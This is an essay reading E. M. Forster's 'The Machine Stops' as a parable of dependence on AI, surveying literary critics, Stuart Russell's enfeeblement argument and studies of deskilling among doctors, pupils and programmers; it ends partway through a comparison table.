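# E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" as a parable of dependence on AI

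## What happens in "The Machine Stops", and what was Forster arguing against?

E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909) is a science-fiction story about a civilisation that lives underground, relies on one machine for everything and dies when that machine breaks down. Forster (1879–1970) was an English novelist, known mainly for *Howards End* and *A Passage to India*. *The Horror of Direct Experience* (2020), an essay in *SFRA Review*, describes the story as his only overtly science-fictional one. Critics mostly ignored it for much of the twentieth century, and in 1962 K. W. Gransden called it "the longest and most tedious" of Forster's stories, as quoted in Engelsberg Ideas' *Great Books*. Later readers saw similarities to the internet in it, and writers on artificial intelligence now cite it too. It appeals to them partly because the civilisation collapses without any revolt by the machines.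 People lose the ability to look after themselves, and then to look after the system that does it for them.

Forster calls that system the Machine. It supplies air, food, medicine, communication and entertainment worldwide. From here on, dependence means relying on a system so heavily that losing it would leave a person or a society without a working substitute. Someone who takes the lift but could climb the stairs does not depend on the lift in this sense. Forster's characters have no substitute for the Machine, and much of the story concerns how they came to be without one.

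### Vashti and Kuno

Vashti lives alone, irritable but content, in a small hexagonal room beneath an island in the southern hemisphere. She has an armchair that moves by machinery, a reading-desk, and buttons for food, clothing, baths, music, literature and her friends. She knows several thousand people but hardly ever meets any of them in person. Her work, so far as she has any, is to give and attend short lectures, which everyone follows from an armchair. She has no teeth or hair and totters when she walks. Her only book, the Book of the Machine, has instructions for every contingency, including which button to press. She kisses it at night when she is sure nobody is watching.

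Vashti's son Kuno lives on the other side of the earth. He calls her on a glowing plate, which shows his face too crudely for her to tell whether he is sad, and asks her to visit him in person. She thinks a visit is pointless because she can already see him on the plate. Eventually she makes the two-day journey by air-ship, and is horrified by its smell, the sunlight and an attendant who puts out a hand to stop her falling.

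Kuno tells her that the authorities have threatened him with Homelessness, which means expulsion to the surface without breathing equipment. He has been outside. The law lets anyone go out with a permit and a respirator, but Kuno had no permit and, worse, found his own way out. He began by walking up and down the railway platform outside his room until "near" and "far" meant something to him again. Then he searched the topmost tunnels for the ventilation shafts the builders had used. He exercised until he could hold his pillow at arm's length for many minutes. Finally he climbed an old ladder in the dark and jumped for a handle in the middle of the shaft's stopper. The escaping air blew him and the stopper out on to the grass of what had once been Wessex, in southern England.

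The outer air hurt him, and his nose and ears bled. He survived by sipping the artificial air that poured out of the shaft and collected in a hollow. From the edge of the hollow he saw ferns, low hills and the setting sun. About sunset the Mending Apparatus, which repairs the Machine, stopped the leak, and after dark it sent up long white "worms" to clear the hollow. They took Kuno along with brushwood and bundles of fern, and he woke in his room. He tells his mother that a woman came to help him when he screamed, and that one of the worms killed her. Vashti decides that he is mad and goes home.

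### How dependence becomes fatal

The first stage comes long before Kuno's climb. The society examines each infant at birth and kills those likely to grow strong, supposedly out of kindness, because an athlete could never be happy in a room. Kuno survived despite having some natural strength, and the Committee refuses his request to become a father. In *Man is the Measure*, an evolutionary reading of the story, Jonsson (2012) calls this artificial selection for a narrow niche. She adds that the biological damage cannot have gone very far, because Kuno fairly quickly builds enough muscle to reach the surface. Custom keeps people in their rooms at least as much as weakness does.

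In the years after Kuno's escape, respirators are abolished, and with them the motor vehicles used on the surface. People lose a fallback, since until then they could leave the Machine's air for a while and come back. Hardly anyone minds, though a few lecturers complain that they have lost access to their subject, until they find that a lecture on the sea is just as good when they compile it from earlier lectures. At about the same time, people begin to worship the Machine openly, and those who will not conform live in danger of Homelessness. Because of this religion, when Kuno later warns his mother that the Machine is stopping, she finds the idea impious as well as absurd.

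Forster's narrator says the two changes expressed tendencies already present in people's minds, whereas Seegert (2010), in *Technology and the Fleshly Interface in Forster's "The Machine Stops"*, reads them as a frightened government's measures against rebels like Kuno. According to the narrator, the Central Committee, the nearest thing to a world government, merely announced the changes and no more caused them than kings caused war. It yielded to "some invincible pressure" whose source nobody knew, and then another pressure took its place. The air-ships show the same drift on a smaller scale. They fly empty because it is easier to keep the service going than to stop it, and when advanced thinkers suggest abolishing them too, they are too much a part of the system to be removed. Nobody in the story controls the Machine or will admit that it is out of hand.

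Meanwhile, no one is left who understands the whole Machine. Its designers are dead. They left full directions, and each of their successors has mastered a portion of them, but the better a worker knows his own duties, the less he understands his neighbour's. Forster writes that people serve the Machine with "increased efficiency and decreased intelligence".

The first faults are small. Gasping sighs spoil Vashti's recordings of Australian symphonies, and she complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which replies that it will see to the matter shortly. She threatens to go to the Central Committee but learns that it takes personal complaints only through the Committee of the Mending Apparatus. She then gives that committee her complaint about its own work, and it promises to forward the complaint in its turn. When she asks whether others have complained, the committee refuses to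 answer. A friend who hears a jarring noise gets the same treatment. As a result, no one outside the committees can tell whether a fault affects only them or the whole Machine.

Then people get used to the faults. Vashti comes to hear the sighs in the music as part of the melody. The artificial fruit goes mouldy, the bath water stinks and the poetry machine produces defective rhymes. People complain bitterly about each fault, then accept it, then forget it. This may be the most damaging stage, because people no longer treat the faults they tolerate as warnings.

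People cannot learn to do without sleep. One day beds fail to appear all over the world, and the narrator dates the collapse of humanity from this slightly comic event. People first look for a saboteur, but the Committee of the Mending Apparatus calms them by admitting that the apparatus itself needs repair. A famous lecturer urges everyone to wait patiently for it to recover, as if it were a sick friend, even though they have no other means of repair. The air turns foul and the light dims. People discuss emergency measures and a provisional dictatorship, and the inhabitants of Sumatra are asked to learn how the central power station works, although it is in France.

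Through all of this the Machine still links its users, so the lecturer can tell a distant audience to have courage. Then, without warning, the communication system stops everywhere at once. The humming that everyone has heard since birth stops too, and the shock of silence kills many thousands outright. Vashti's door still opens because it works on a simple hinge with no connection to the power station. Outside, people are fighting around the electric bells to call trains that cannot come, and some are shouting for respirators.

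Forster never explains what broke. Jonsson fairly calls him vague on the technical details. SF Encyclopedia's *Forster, E M* attributes the stoppage to accumulated entropy, but Forster did not use that word. His narrator remarks that humanity had "exploited the riches of nature too far", but Forster does not develop the hint. The cause he implies most strongly is that people no longer understood the Machine, which explains why nobody could mend the faults but not why they began. Perhaps he thought faults needed no explaining in a machine so large and so old.

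### The surface and the ending

The story suggests that the surface is habitable, though summaries often say that people live underground because it is not. Vashti believes this too, and tells Kuno that the surface is only dust and mud and that the outer air would kill him. The narrator also says that the air kills those whom the authorities expel. But Kuno finds grass and ferns there, and a woman who evidently breathes without help. In the last scene he tells his mother that he has seen the surface people, spoken to them and loved them, and that they are hiding in the mist and the ferns until the civilisation below them stops.

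The reader has only Kuno's word for this, but nothing in the story contradicts it, and there is little evidence for the official view. Vashti knows that a few of those expelled after an earlier rebellion crawled away from the exits, and she assumes that they died. Seegert infers, probably rightly, that the air has enough oxygen but people accustomed to the Machine can no longer breathe it. Kuno also mentions that the cities' builders worked underground by day and went home to the surface each evening. On this reading, life inside the Machine largely created the danger outside, and abolishing respirators was worse than it looks because it kept people from returning to a world where they could live.

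Kuno has by then been moved to a room near his mother's, and the two find each other in the dark tunnel among the dying. He kisses her. She asks whether there is any hope, and he says there is none for them. When he tells her about the people on the surface, she objects that tomorrow "some fool will start the Machine again". Kuno replies that this will never happen, because humanity has learnt its lesson. As he speaks, an air-ship crashes through the city and kills them both. Forster does not indicate whether Kuno is right. Vashti's objection is a good one, and Kuno dies before he can give more than his faith in answer to it.

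Just before this, the narrator compares civilisation to a garment in which humanity has strangled itself. The garment was harmless, he says, as long as people could take it off at will. Both academic critics object to this image. Seegert replies that no technology-free body exists underneath, because human bodies evolved along with clothing and tools. Jonsson makes a similar point using the example of fire, arguing that people have needed tools to survive for far longer than Forster's "centuries of wrong". She faults the Machine for being inflexible and for shutting out the rest of the environment, so that nobody can adapt to anything else. Her version of the warning is better than Forster's own, because the narrator's reasoning would make even warm clothing a sin against the body if people could not do without it.

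### Which of Wells's heavens?

*The Oxford and Cambridge Review* published the story in November 1909. Forster (1928) placed it first among the six pieces in *The eternal moment, and other stories*, all written before 1914, and his short preface gives no hint of what he was arguing against. In the 1947 introduction to his collected short stories, he called it "a reaction to one of the earlier heavens of H. G. Wells", as quoted in LitCharts' *The Machine Stops*. NYU's *The Machine Stops*, an entry in a medical-humanities database, cites the American edition of the same year and gives the phrase as "a counterblast to one of the heavens". Neither wording names a book, and several could fit, because Wells was both the leading English writer of scientific romances and a serious planner of ideal societies.

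LitCharts suggests *The Time Machine* (1895) as one possibility. The feebleness of the Eloi, the pretty and helpless surface people of Wells's far future, supports this, and Seegert compares Vashti to them. But Chiyoko Mukai, 向井 (2010), points out in *E.M.フォースターのS.F.「機械は止まる」* that humanity in the novel has degenerated and split into a beautiful race above ground and an ugly one below; this is hardly a heaven. SF Encyclopedia treats the novel as a model for the form of Forster's story, a warning look into the future, and this seems right.

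Glenn (2019), in *Best 1909 Adventures (7)*, points to Wells's *When the Sleeper Wakes* (1899), whose Londoners live in a many-tiered underground society joined by a vast rail network. The settings are similar, and Kuno does his first training on a railway platform. But Glenn relies only on this similarity, which does not show which of Wells's ideas Forster meant to answer.

There is a fuller argument for *A Modern Utopia* (1905), in which Wells proposed a rational World State. Tearle (2021), in *A Summary and Analysis of E. M. Forster's 'The Machine Stops'*, thinks it the probable target. SF Encyclopedia says that Forster acknowledged this, which is more than the 1947 sentence supports. Flaherty (2020), in *'The Machine Stops'*, makes the detailed case, arguing that Forster answered the book at almost every level and parodied its policies on the family, euthanasia and expulsion. In the story,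 the Book of the Machine ends parents' duties at the moment of birth, and the authorities ration euthanasia so that deaths never exceed births. Where Wells foresaw regular travel and variety, Forster has empty air-ships flying between identical cities. Flaherty also finds in Wells the idea of making a whole society function like a machine. On this account, Forster thought that a state designed to produce vigorous, enterprising citizens would unintentionally produce sickly and credulous ones. *A Modern Utopia* is the best-supported answer, though Forster may well have borrowed his scenery from the older romances.

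Forster's targets besides Wells included aestheticism, according to Seegert and *The Horror of Direct Experience*. Followers of this late-nineteenth-century movement, as Seegert puts it, were keen to experience the world wholly through art. An attack on aestheticism would explain why Vashti, who lectures on music and prizes ideas above everything, finds no ideas in the Himalayas, the Caucasus or Greece when she sees them from the air-ship, and has the blinds closed.

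## Who uses the story in arguments about AI, and what do they take it to show?

The fullest argument about AI to draw on the story comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Harris (2016) listed it in November 2016 as the story discussed in a podcast with him. Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, summarised the plot and quoted Kuno at length. In 2020 he repeated the argument to Robert Wiblin in 80,000 Hours' podcast episode *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*. In both the book and the episode, his subject was enfeeblement, his word for the loss of ability, knowledge and autonomy that comes from leaving too much to machines. This can happen without the machines malfunctioning or rebelling. Russell told Wiblin that a human race without purpose would be a disaster, and named it alongside nuclear war and climate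 change.

### Why would anyone go on learning?

Each generation has to learn again what the last one knew, and books are only useful if someone reads them. Russell reckons that the hundred billion or more people who have ever lived spent about a trillion person-years on learning and teaching, or roughly ten years each. They did it because civilisation would otherwise have collapsed. He thinks that grades and Nobel prizes exist mostly because learning was useful in this way. Now people can put their knowledge into machines that apply it by themselves. Once machines do all the necessary work, people will no longer have a practical reason to learn, and Russell suspects that the habit of learning could then decay very quickly. He expects the loss to be hard to reverse.

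Russell calls this outcome a tragedy of the commons, in which each person does what seems sensible and everyone ends up worse off without anyone having to choose it. Years of hard study may look pointless to someone whose machine already has the skill, but if everybody reasons that way, humanity loses its autonomy. This argument is mostly about people who never acquire an ability, whereas skill atrophy is the decline of an ability a person once had. Studies of adults who have recently started using AI can therefore test only part of Russell's argument.

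Wiblin doubted that people would lose the motive to learn. He said that plenty of people already learn things that are useless in their jobs, and that AI could make education far more entertaining. Russell answered that curiosity depends on upbringing, and that children who grow up in the wild do not write poetry or try to learn physics. When Wiblin suggested that people could throw parties or do whatever they found most fulfilling, Russell replied that culture also determines what people find fulfilling. He mentioned Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Never Let Me Go*, in which cloned people accept that they exist to supply organs. His point about upbringing is a fair answer to anyone who thinks curiosity develops on its own, but it is weaker as a prediction, because the children in his example lack language and human company as well as any practical reason to study.

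Russell offered the story as a picture of what such a culture might be like. Everyone in it has what they need, nobody has a useful job, and the most useful thing they can think of is to listen to online lectures. But Forster's characters are still interested in learning. Vashti's days are full of lectures, and when Kuno wakes in his room after his escape, his friends are calling down the speaking-tubes to ask whether he has come across any new ideas lately. They do this without any economic motive, much as Wiblin expected. However, they no longer learn things they could use or check against the world. Hardly anyone seems to wonder how the power station works until the air is already foul. So the story is a better illustration of learning separated from practice than of an end to learning.

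Russell's remedy is to build AI systems whose only purpose is to satisfy human preferences. He told 80,000 Hours that people, in the long run, prefer not to be feeble and overdependent. A properly designed machine would therefore sometimes refuse to tie a person's shoelaces, as parents do once a child is old enough to learn. Forster's Machine also refuses people's requests, but not for their own good. It turns down Vashti's requests for euthanasia, for example, only because euthanasia is rationed.

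Russell himself acknowledges that people may not accept a machine's refusal to help. He points out that children cannot switch off their parents, whereas adults could switch off an unhelpful machine or buy a more compliant one. He concludes that the solution is cultural rather than technical, and calls for a movement towards autonomy and ability, similar to a modern version of Sparta's military ethos. He adds that people might need superintelligent machines to help bring this about, though that would mean relying on machines to reduce dependence on them. In the interview he admitted that he had no solution. He did propose decades of research and educational reform to turn childcare, care of the old and similar work into highly skilled professions, so that people would still have something worth becoming good at.

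### Breakdown, understanding and control

The economic historian Robert Skidelsky starts from the story's ending in *Letter to the TLS on AI*, which he wrote to the *Times Literary Supplement* on 22 July 2024, three days after a faulty software update had disabled millions of computers around the world. He listed the cancelled flights, postponed operations and frozen supply chains, and was surprised that nobody had mentioned Forster. The comparison is a useful reminder of how much now depends on systems that few people notice. But only the letter's title connects the outage with AI, because the cause he describes is a bug in a routine update. Forster's civilisation also dies because its people cannot repair the Machine, whereas the 2024 disruption was fixed within hours or, in some cases, days, by Skidelsky's own account.

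Other writers take up that loss of understanding. Ferrara (2025), in *The machine never stops*, finds in the story trust in systems that people do not fully understand and a growing dependence on AI for knowledge, which he thinks is self-reinforcing. An UnHerd essay on the story suggests that the point at which nobody understands "the monster as a whole" may already have come with AI. The comparison is loose because the Machine once had designers who understood it, whereas nobody has ever fully understood the inner workings of a large neural network. Xing (2026), in *Before the Machine Stops*, reads the story as a parable of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people actually want, but not in the narrow technical sense. That qualification is sensible because the Machine does roughly what its users ask for most of the story.

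The Cosmos Institute, which promotes human autonomy in the age of AI, uses the story to make a political argument. In its essay *The Machine Stops: Will AI Lead to Freedom or Control?*, the institute's founder presents Vashti and Kuno as two possible futures, one passive and the other self-reliant. He fears what the essay calls soft despotism, a danger foreseen by Alexis de Tocqueville, the nineteenth-century French writer on democracy. Under soft despotism, a centralised system promises safety, convenience and equality while it wears away people's independence, and they may lose the ability to recognise the threat before they notice what they have lost. The essay names two sources of this danger: recommender systems, which choose what people see online, and top-down regulation of AI. The institute estimates that recommender systems mediate about 20 per cent of waking life. The founder's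 worry is close to the thesis of gradual disempowerment, which holds that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI takes over their role in each.

The story supports the case against regulation less than the essay implies. Vashti obeys a remote Central Committee, but the Committee of the Mending Apparatus handles complaints about itself, so she has nobody else to turn to. A supporter of regulation could cite that scene as a reason for independent inspectors. The writer Greg Olear, in a passage quoted in Better Living through Beowulf's *A Novel Predicted A.I., Zoom, the Internet*, worries instead about the greedy and cruel men who, in his view, own the Machine of 2025. The blog replies that Forster leaves out the people who run the Machine, and that readers must go to Orwell for them. This seems right, and it helps explain why people with opposed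 politics can all use the story.

In *Thinking Through the Dream of Automation*, the philosopher Brincker (2026) traces possible harms to the loss of conditions that let people fit what they experience through a medium into a picture of the world. She does not blame automation itself, or the fact that the experience is mediated. The conditions concern time, finding one's way, and the company of other people. Kuno's walks on the railway platform illustrate the second. Brincker compares the story with addictive design and with personalisation based on users' data, but grants that today's trends differ from Forster's vision. One difference is that his cities are all alike, whereas personalised feeds can show two neighbours different things. On her account, the amount of automation in people's lives matters less than whether they can still work out where they are and compare their experiences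 with others.

### Tenth-hand ideas

The passage that commentators most readily apply to AI summaries comes soon after the abolition of respirators, when one of the most advanced lecturers argues against learning anything first-hand. He says that first-hand ideas do not really exist, only physical impressions produced by love and fear, and that nobody could build a philosophy on them. "Let your ideas be second-hand, and if possible tenth-hand," he advises, because that removes them from direct observation. His subject is the French Revolution, but he tells his audience not to learn anything about it. They should instead learn what he thinks Enicharmon thought Urizen thought, and so on back through the historian Thomas Carlyle to Mirabeau, who took part in the Revolution.

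The lecturer argues that the intermediaries must be many and varied so that each can correct the others: Urizen offsets the scepticism of Ho-Yung, and he himself offsets the impetuosity of Gutch. Real historians also correct one another, but they can go back to the documents. In his scheme nobody does, so any mistake that all the intermediaries share survives. He looks forward to a generation that will see the Revolution as it would have happened in the days of the Machine. UnHerd's essay rightly objects that this kind of history only repeats the assumptions of the present.

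The same man later urges everyone to wait patiently while the Mending Apparatus recovers. People who have learned to distrust direct observation can't easily argue with him, even when they can smell that the air is foul.

Solove, a law professor at George Washington University, applies the passage to Google in *A Century Ago, E.M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" Predicted How AI*. Google increasingly answers searches with an AI summary, and he complains that readers who used to find original work now get a processed version of it. He also quotes Forster's remark that the glowing plate on which Vashti sees her son loses the finer shades of expression, just as artificial fruit lacks the bloom of a real grape, but that people long ago settled for "good enough". Solove thinks they are doing the same with AI text, which often reads smoothly at a skim but is hollow on closer reading.

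Solove's second complaint, that the summaries draw on living writers and then deprive them of readers, has no counterpart in the story. He quotes the columnist Drew Magary, who says that publishers lost about a quarter or more of their traffic when Google made outside links less prominent. That figure is evidence of harm to publishers, but it does not show whether readers of summaries know less than they otherwise would, and Solove offers little beyond his own impression on that point.

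The complaint is also older than AI summaries. The Los Angeles Times' *A great author foresaw our discontent with the 'Internet of Things'* (2015) was criticising the internet in general when it described the ideas in Vashti's world as "premasticated hand-me-downs". Textbooks and encyclopaedias are second-hand too, and it would be hard to learn much without them. An AI summary that links to its sources is one step removed from them, and readers can still open the links. The lecturer's chain is a closer match when AI systems summarise pages that other AI systems wrote, or when readers stop following the links.

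The same process has slightly distorted retellings of the story. Skidelsky dates it to 1906 instead of 1909 and attributes its last exchange to survivors, although the speakers, Vashti and Kuno, die moments later. Solove calls the Earth's surface unlivable, but in the story that is only what the authorities claim. In November 2023, a research project called Imagining the Digital Future asked people how AI would have changed life by 2040. One respondent feared the world of Forster's story and quoted Kuno's speech against the Machine, omitting a phrase about love without marking the omission. Russell omits the same phrase when he quotes the speech in *Human Compatible*, so the respondent may well have taken it from there.

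### What can a story prove?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, objected to arguing from fiction in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, first published in 2007. His examples are *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*, but much of what he says applies to Forster. He argues that storytellers choose events because they make a good story, and the most likely future may make a dull one. Storytellers also have to pick one outcome and fill in the details, so they cannot express uncertainty as a forecaster can by giving probabilities for several outcomes. Readers then give all those details a short name and start to treat them as a single possibility. They use the events much as they would use a case from history, even though they do not believe the events happened. Yudkowsky thinks the worst effect is that other people's imagined futures stop readers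 from thinking about the future for themselves.

"The Machine Stops" combines five features: one Machine for the whole world, no spare for any vital part, a population that cannot live outdoors, nobody who understands the whole Machine, and a religion that makes doubt dangerous. Each detail makes the collapse easier to imagine but the complete scenario less likely. If, purely for illustration, each feature had an even chance of coming true, independently of the others, the chance of all five would be about 3 per cent.

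Selection is also a problem. According to a summary that MinibearRex (2011) reposted on the forum LessWrong, fictional events are an unrepresentative sample of the real world. People also choose which old stories to remember. Russell praises Forster for anticipating videoconferencing, iPads and online courses. These correct predictions are a large part of why people still discuss the story, but they concern gadgets and habits, and lend little support to Forster's account of how a civilisation ends. People who call him a prophet give much less attention to the killing of strong infants and the worship of an instruction book.

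Yudkowsky complains that films about robot armies make people ask who would win. That complaint applies less to Forster's story, which has no enemy to defeat and so can draw attention to dangers that the films hide. But the story also biases readers towards looking for a total collapse, and perhaps towards overlooking a long, comfortable decline in which everything keeps working.

Wei Dai, another writer on LessWrong, answered Yudkowsky in *Fictional Evidence vs Fictional Insight*. By fictional insight he means that fiction can expose a reader to an idea or hypothesis they "hadn't considered before", as a later post, *Learning from counterfactuals*, puts it. Dillon, in *Storylistening*, goes further and treats science fiction as a set of models for reasoning about possible futures and the paths to them. Dillon and Craig want such narrative evidence to be used alongside other kinds.

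Forster's story is a useful model of how a society of competent specialists could lose the ability to repair what it depends on, without anyone intending it. Readers can look for the same steps in a real organisation. The story is not evidence of how often such a thing happens, and even its steps need checking, because an author can make an unlikely event feel natural. For instance, nobody in the story's world seems to have kept a second power station, and the plot depends on that.

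Dillon, Craig and Tasker, in *From Storytelling and Narrative Persuasion to Storylistening and Narrative Evidence*, distinguish telling stories to persuade from listening to them for information. Most of the writers here do some of both. A rough test of how much an argument depends on Forster's story is to remove the story and see what remains. Russell's argument would keep every step, including the doubtful one about how fast learning would decay. Skidelsky's letter depends more on the story, since without it only a list of things that stopped working one Friday would remain.

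## Do people lose abilities when AI does the work, and what happens when it is taken away?

Russell's argument about the motive to learn depends on how quickly people lose abilities once machines do the work, which he could only guess. Researchers have begun to measure this, one task at a time. Some study skill atrophy in people who could do the job before the tool arrived, and others study beginners, who may never acquire the skill. The remedies differ because people who have lost a skill may recover it with practice, while those who never had it must learn it from scratch.

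### Experienced doctors

Much of the evidence on atrophy comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system at the end of 2021. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. The system was on or off depending on the date, so they still did some examinations without it. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients in the three months before the system arrived, and in 22.4 per cent of the 648 patients they examined without it in the three months after. The 95 per cent confidence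 interval for that six-point drop is 1.6 to 10.5 points.

The comparison was not randomised, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggested that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. Detection rates also fell most at the two centres where they had been highest at the start. Budzyń and colleagues accept that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high figures to fall back by chance.

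Another figure in the study is harder to explain by lost skill alone. With the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, still below their unaided rate before it was introduced. If the AI helped, they should have beaten their old rate, unless something else was lowering the results. The data also fit a different explanation from Budzyń and colleagues, who suggest that earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI because regular use had already depressed the unaided results in the comparison group.

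Even if the AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. The researchers suppose that doctors who rely on the system become less motivated and less focused when it is off. Osmani doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks the doctors may have changed their habits instead. Doctors who have got used to waiting for a box on the screen might look carefully again once the box is permanently removed.

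*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tested how doctors' performance changed when AI was introduced and then removed. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, and did 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. The researchers measured the share of examinations that found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across. For the six experienced doctors, this was 28.3 per cent before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent after its removal, with no significant change at any point. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI. Their rate after its removal was 36.3 per cent, but after adjustment for differences between patients, this was no better or worse than at the start.

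The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that deskilling may fade after doctors stop using AI. Their trial has its own weaknesses. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and doctors judged the size of polyps by eye. Doctors may also have improved enough over two years of ordinary practice to hide a small loss of skill from using AI.

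A longer study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025), followed doctors who kept using AI at a centre that had installed the system in half of its examination rooms. Over three years, detection in the other rooms did not decline, and doctors who had already been good at finding adenomas kept improving without AI. The study covered 53 doctors, according to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), but it was not randomised either. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. That study is a reason to keep checking how doctors perform without AI, but it falls well short of showing that experienced doctors lose their skills.

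### Pupils and programmers who are still learning

The evidence about beginners is more worrying. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) describes a field experiment with nearly a thousand maths pupils at a high school. Some pupils practised with GPT Base, a plain chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4. Others used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but guided them through the reasoning step by step. A third group had no AI. According to Live in the Future, a website that discusses the study, practice scores were 48 per cent higher with GPT Base and 127 per cent higher with GPT Tutor than without AI.

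The pupils then took an exam without AI. Those who had used GPT Base scored 17 per cent lower than those who had never had access. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the magazine of Hamsa Bastani's business school, they had relied on the software to solve the problems and had not learned the concepts well enough. GPT Tutor largely removed this harm, but its users' enormous lead in practice did not carry over to the exam either, so good work with AI is weak evidence of what a pupil has learned. The GPT Base pupils missed a chance to gain a skill rather than losing one they already had. The experiment covered one school and one subject, and it did not show whether they caught up later.

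Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found something similar among working programmers. They gave 52 people up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none had used before. Half had a chatbot that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes composing questions for the chatbot. The gap in quiz scores was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill programmers most need when checking an AI's code. People without the chatbot had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves.

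How people used the chatbot seems to have mattered a great deal. Four participants had it write all the code, finished fastest and averaged 39 per cent on the quiz. Two others also had it write the code but then asked it questions until they understood the result, and averaged 86 per cent. Seven asked only about concepts, fixed their own errors and averaged 65 per cent. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the more curious or able may have chosen the better ones. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it did not measure how much people retained later. Shen and Tamkin expect newer tools, which write code with less prompting, to harm learning more.

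Their early trials showed another sign of dependence. In the first, 35 per cent of the people told to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25 per cent still did after explicit warnings. They may only have wanted to finish quickly and collect their fee, but people in most workplaces have a similar motive.

AI does not always hold beginners back. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies than those who trained conventionally, though the study was retrospective and included only six doctors. The result may differ from the one for GPT Base because trainees still have to look at the polyps the tool points out.

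Reviews of the school research are cautious. The November edition of AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), from Stanford, counts 52 papers that can test cause and effect, up from 20 in March. Only five of the new studies of students took place in American schools. Schwartz (2026), covering the review for Education Week in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, reported that students generally learned more when AI gave explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but that neither use helped consistently. The March edition, by Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026), had found clear gains while students had access to AI and mixed results when they worked without it. Many of the studies were short, and some were single 20-minute experiments. Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, describes an audit that found serious flaws in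 more positive summaries of the research.

In the survey behind *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 64.2 per cent of programmers named skill degradation as a challenge and 73.7 per cent named over-dependence. These are opinions, and nobody tested the programmers' skills. In the interviews, 19 of 20 programmers said that they developed some understanding before handing unfamiliar work to AI. One, however, had built a project in an unfamiliar technology and could check what it did but not its code. This programmer could not have repaired the project alone, even though they had not forgotten anything.

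### A narrow and unreliable niche

These studies are only loosely comparable to Forster's story. The decline he describes takes centuries, while the longest of the studies lasted less than four years. His society also kills strong infants, so its people are weak partly through breeding, which has no parallel in a classroom or a clinic. Each study covers a single task, and the participants presumably went on reading, cooking and finding their way about as before. The results for beginners are closer to the story than the results for doctors, because Vashti never learned to breathe the outer air or repair a power station in the first place.

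A more basic objection to treating these losses as a warning is that every society depends on tools and specialists. Hardly anyone in a modern city could grow enough food to live on, make antibiotics or repair a water main. People gave up those abilities or never acquired them, and most live longer and better than their self-sufficient ancestors did. On this view, work should be judged by how good it is with the tools people actually have, so a doctor who finds fewer adenomas without AI is no more alarming than a carpenter who is slow without a power saw.

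Jonsson accepts most of this but still finds a warning in the story. She points out that even Robinson Crusoe, the model of self-reliance, fetched tools from his wrecked ship. In her view, Forster's people die because they have adapted to a "narrow and unreliable niche", not because they adapted at all. They can live only inside the Machine, and the Machine can fail. Jonsson compares it to a sinking ship where passengers are kept below deck and the concept of the ocean is rejected. She likewise argues that an incomplete survival handbook, such as the Book of the Machine, can still be useful but becomes fatal when people believe it is complete and dismiss everything else.

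Her reading improves on the objection by separating kinds of dependence that the objection treats alike. City-dwellers depend on a great many farmers, who work in different climates and know how to farm. If one region's harvest fails, another can usually send food. A hospital whose doctors all rely on one company's AI, and have stopped practising without it, has a narrower niche. How unreliable that niche is depends on how often the AI fails and what the doctors can do when it does.

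### When averages stop mattering

An invented example shows the trade-off. Suppose a worker produces 100 units a day without a tool and 130 with it, but after some years of using it can produce only 80 without it. If the tool is missing for a fraction *p* of the time, average output is 130(1 − *p*) + 80*p*, or 130 − 50*p*. The tool would have to be missing more than 60 per cent of the time before the worker produced less than someone who had never used it. If it is missing 5 per cent of the time, average output is 127.5, so by this measure a large loss of skill hardly matters.

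The colonoscopy studies provide real figures for the same three situations. The studies counted different growths, so the figures in this table can be compared within a row but not across rows.

| | Before the tool | With the tool | Without it, after using it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented worker | 100 | 130 | 80 |
| Polish doctors (Budzyń and colleagues) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norwegian doctors, experienced (Pedersen and colleagues) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
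| Norwegian doctors, less experienced (Pedersen and colleagues) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

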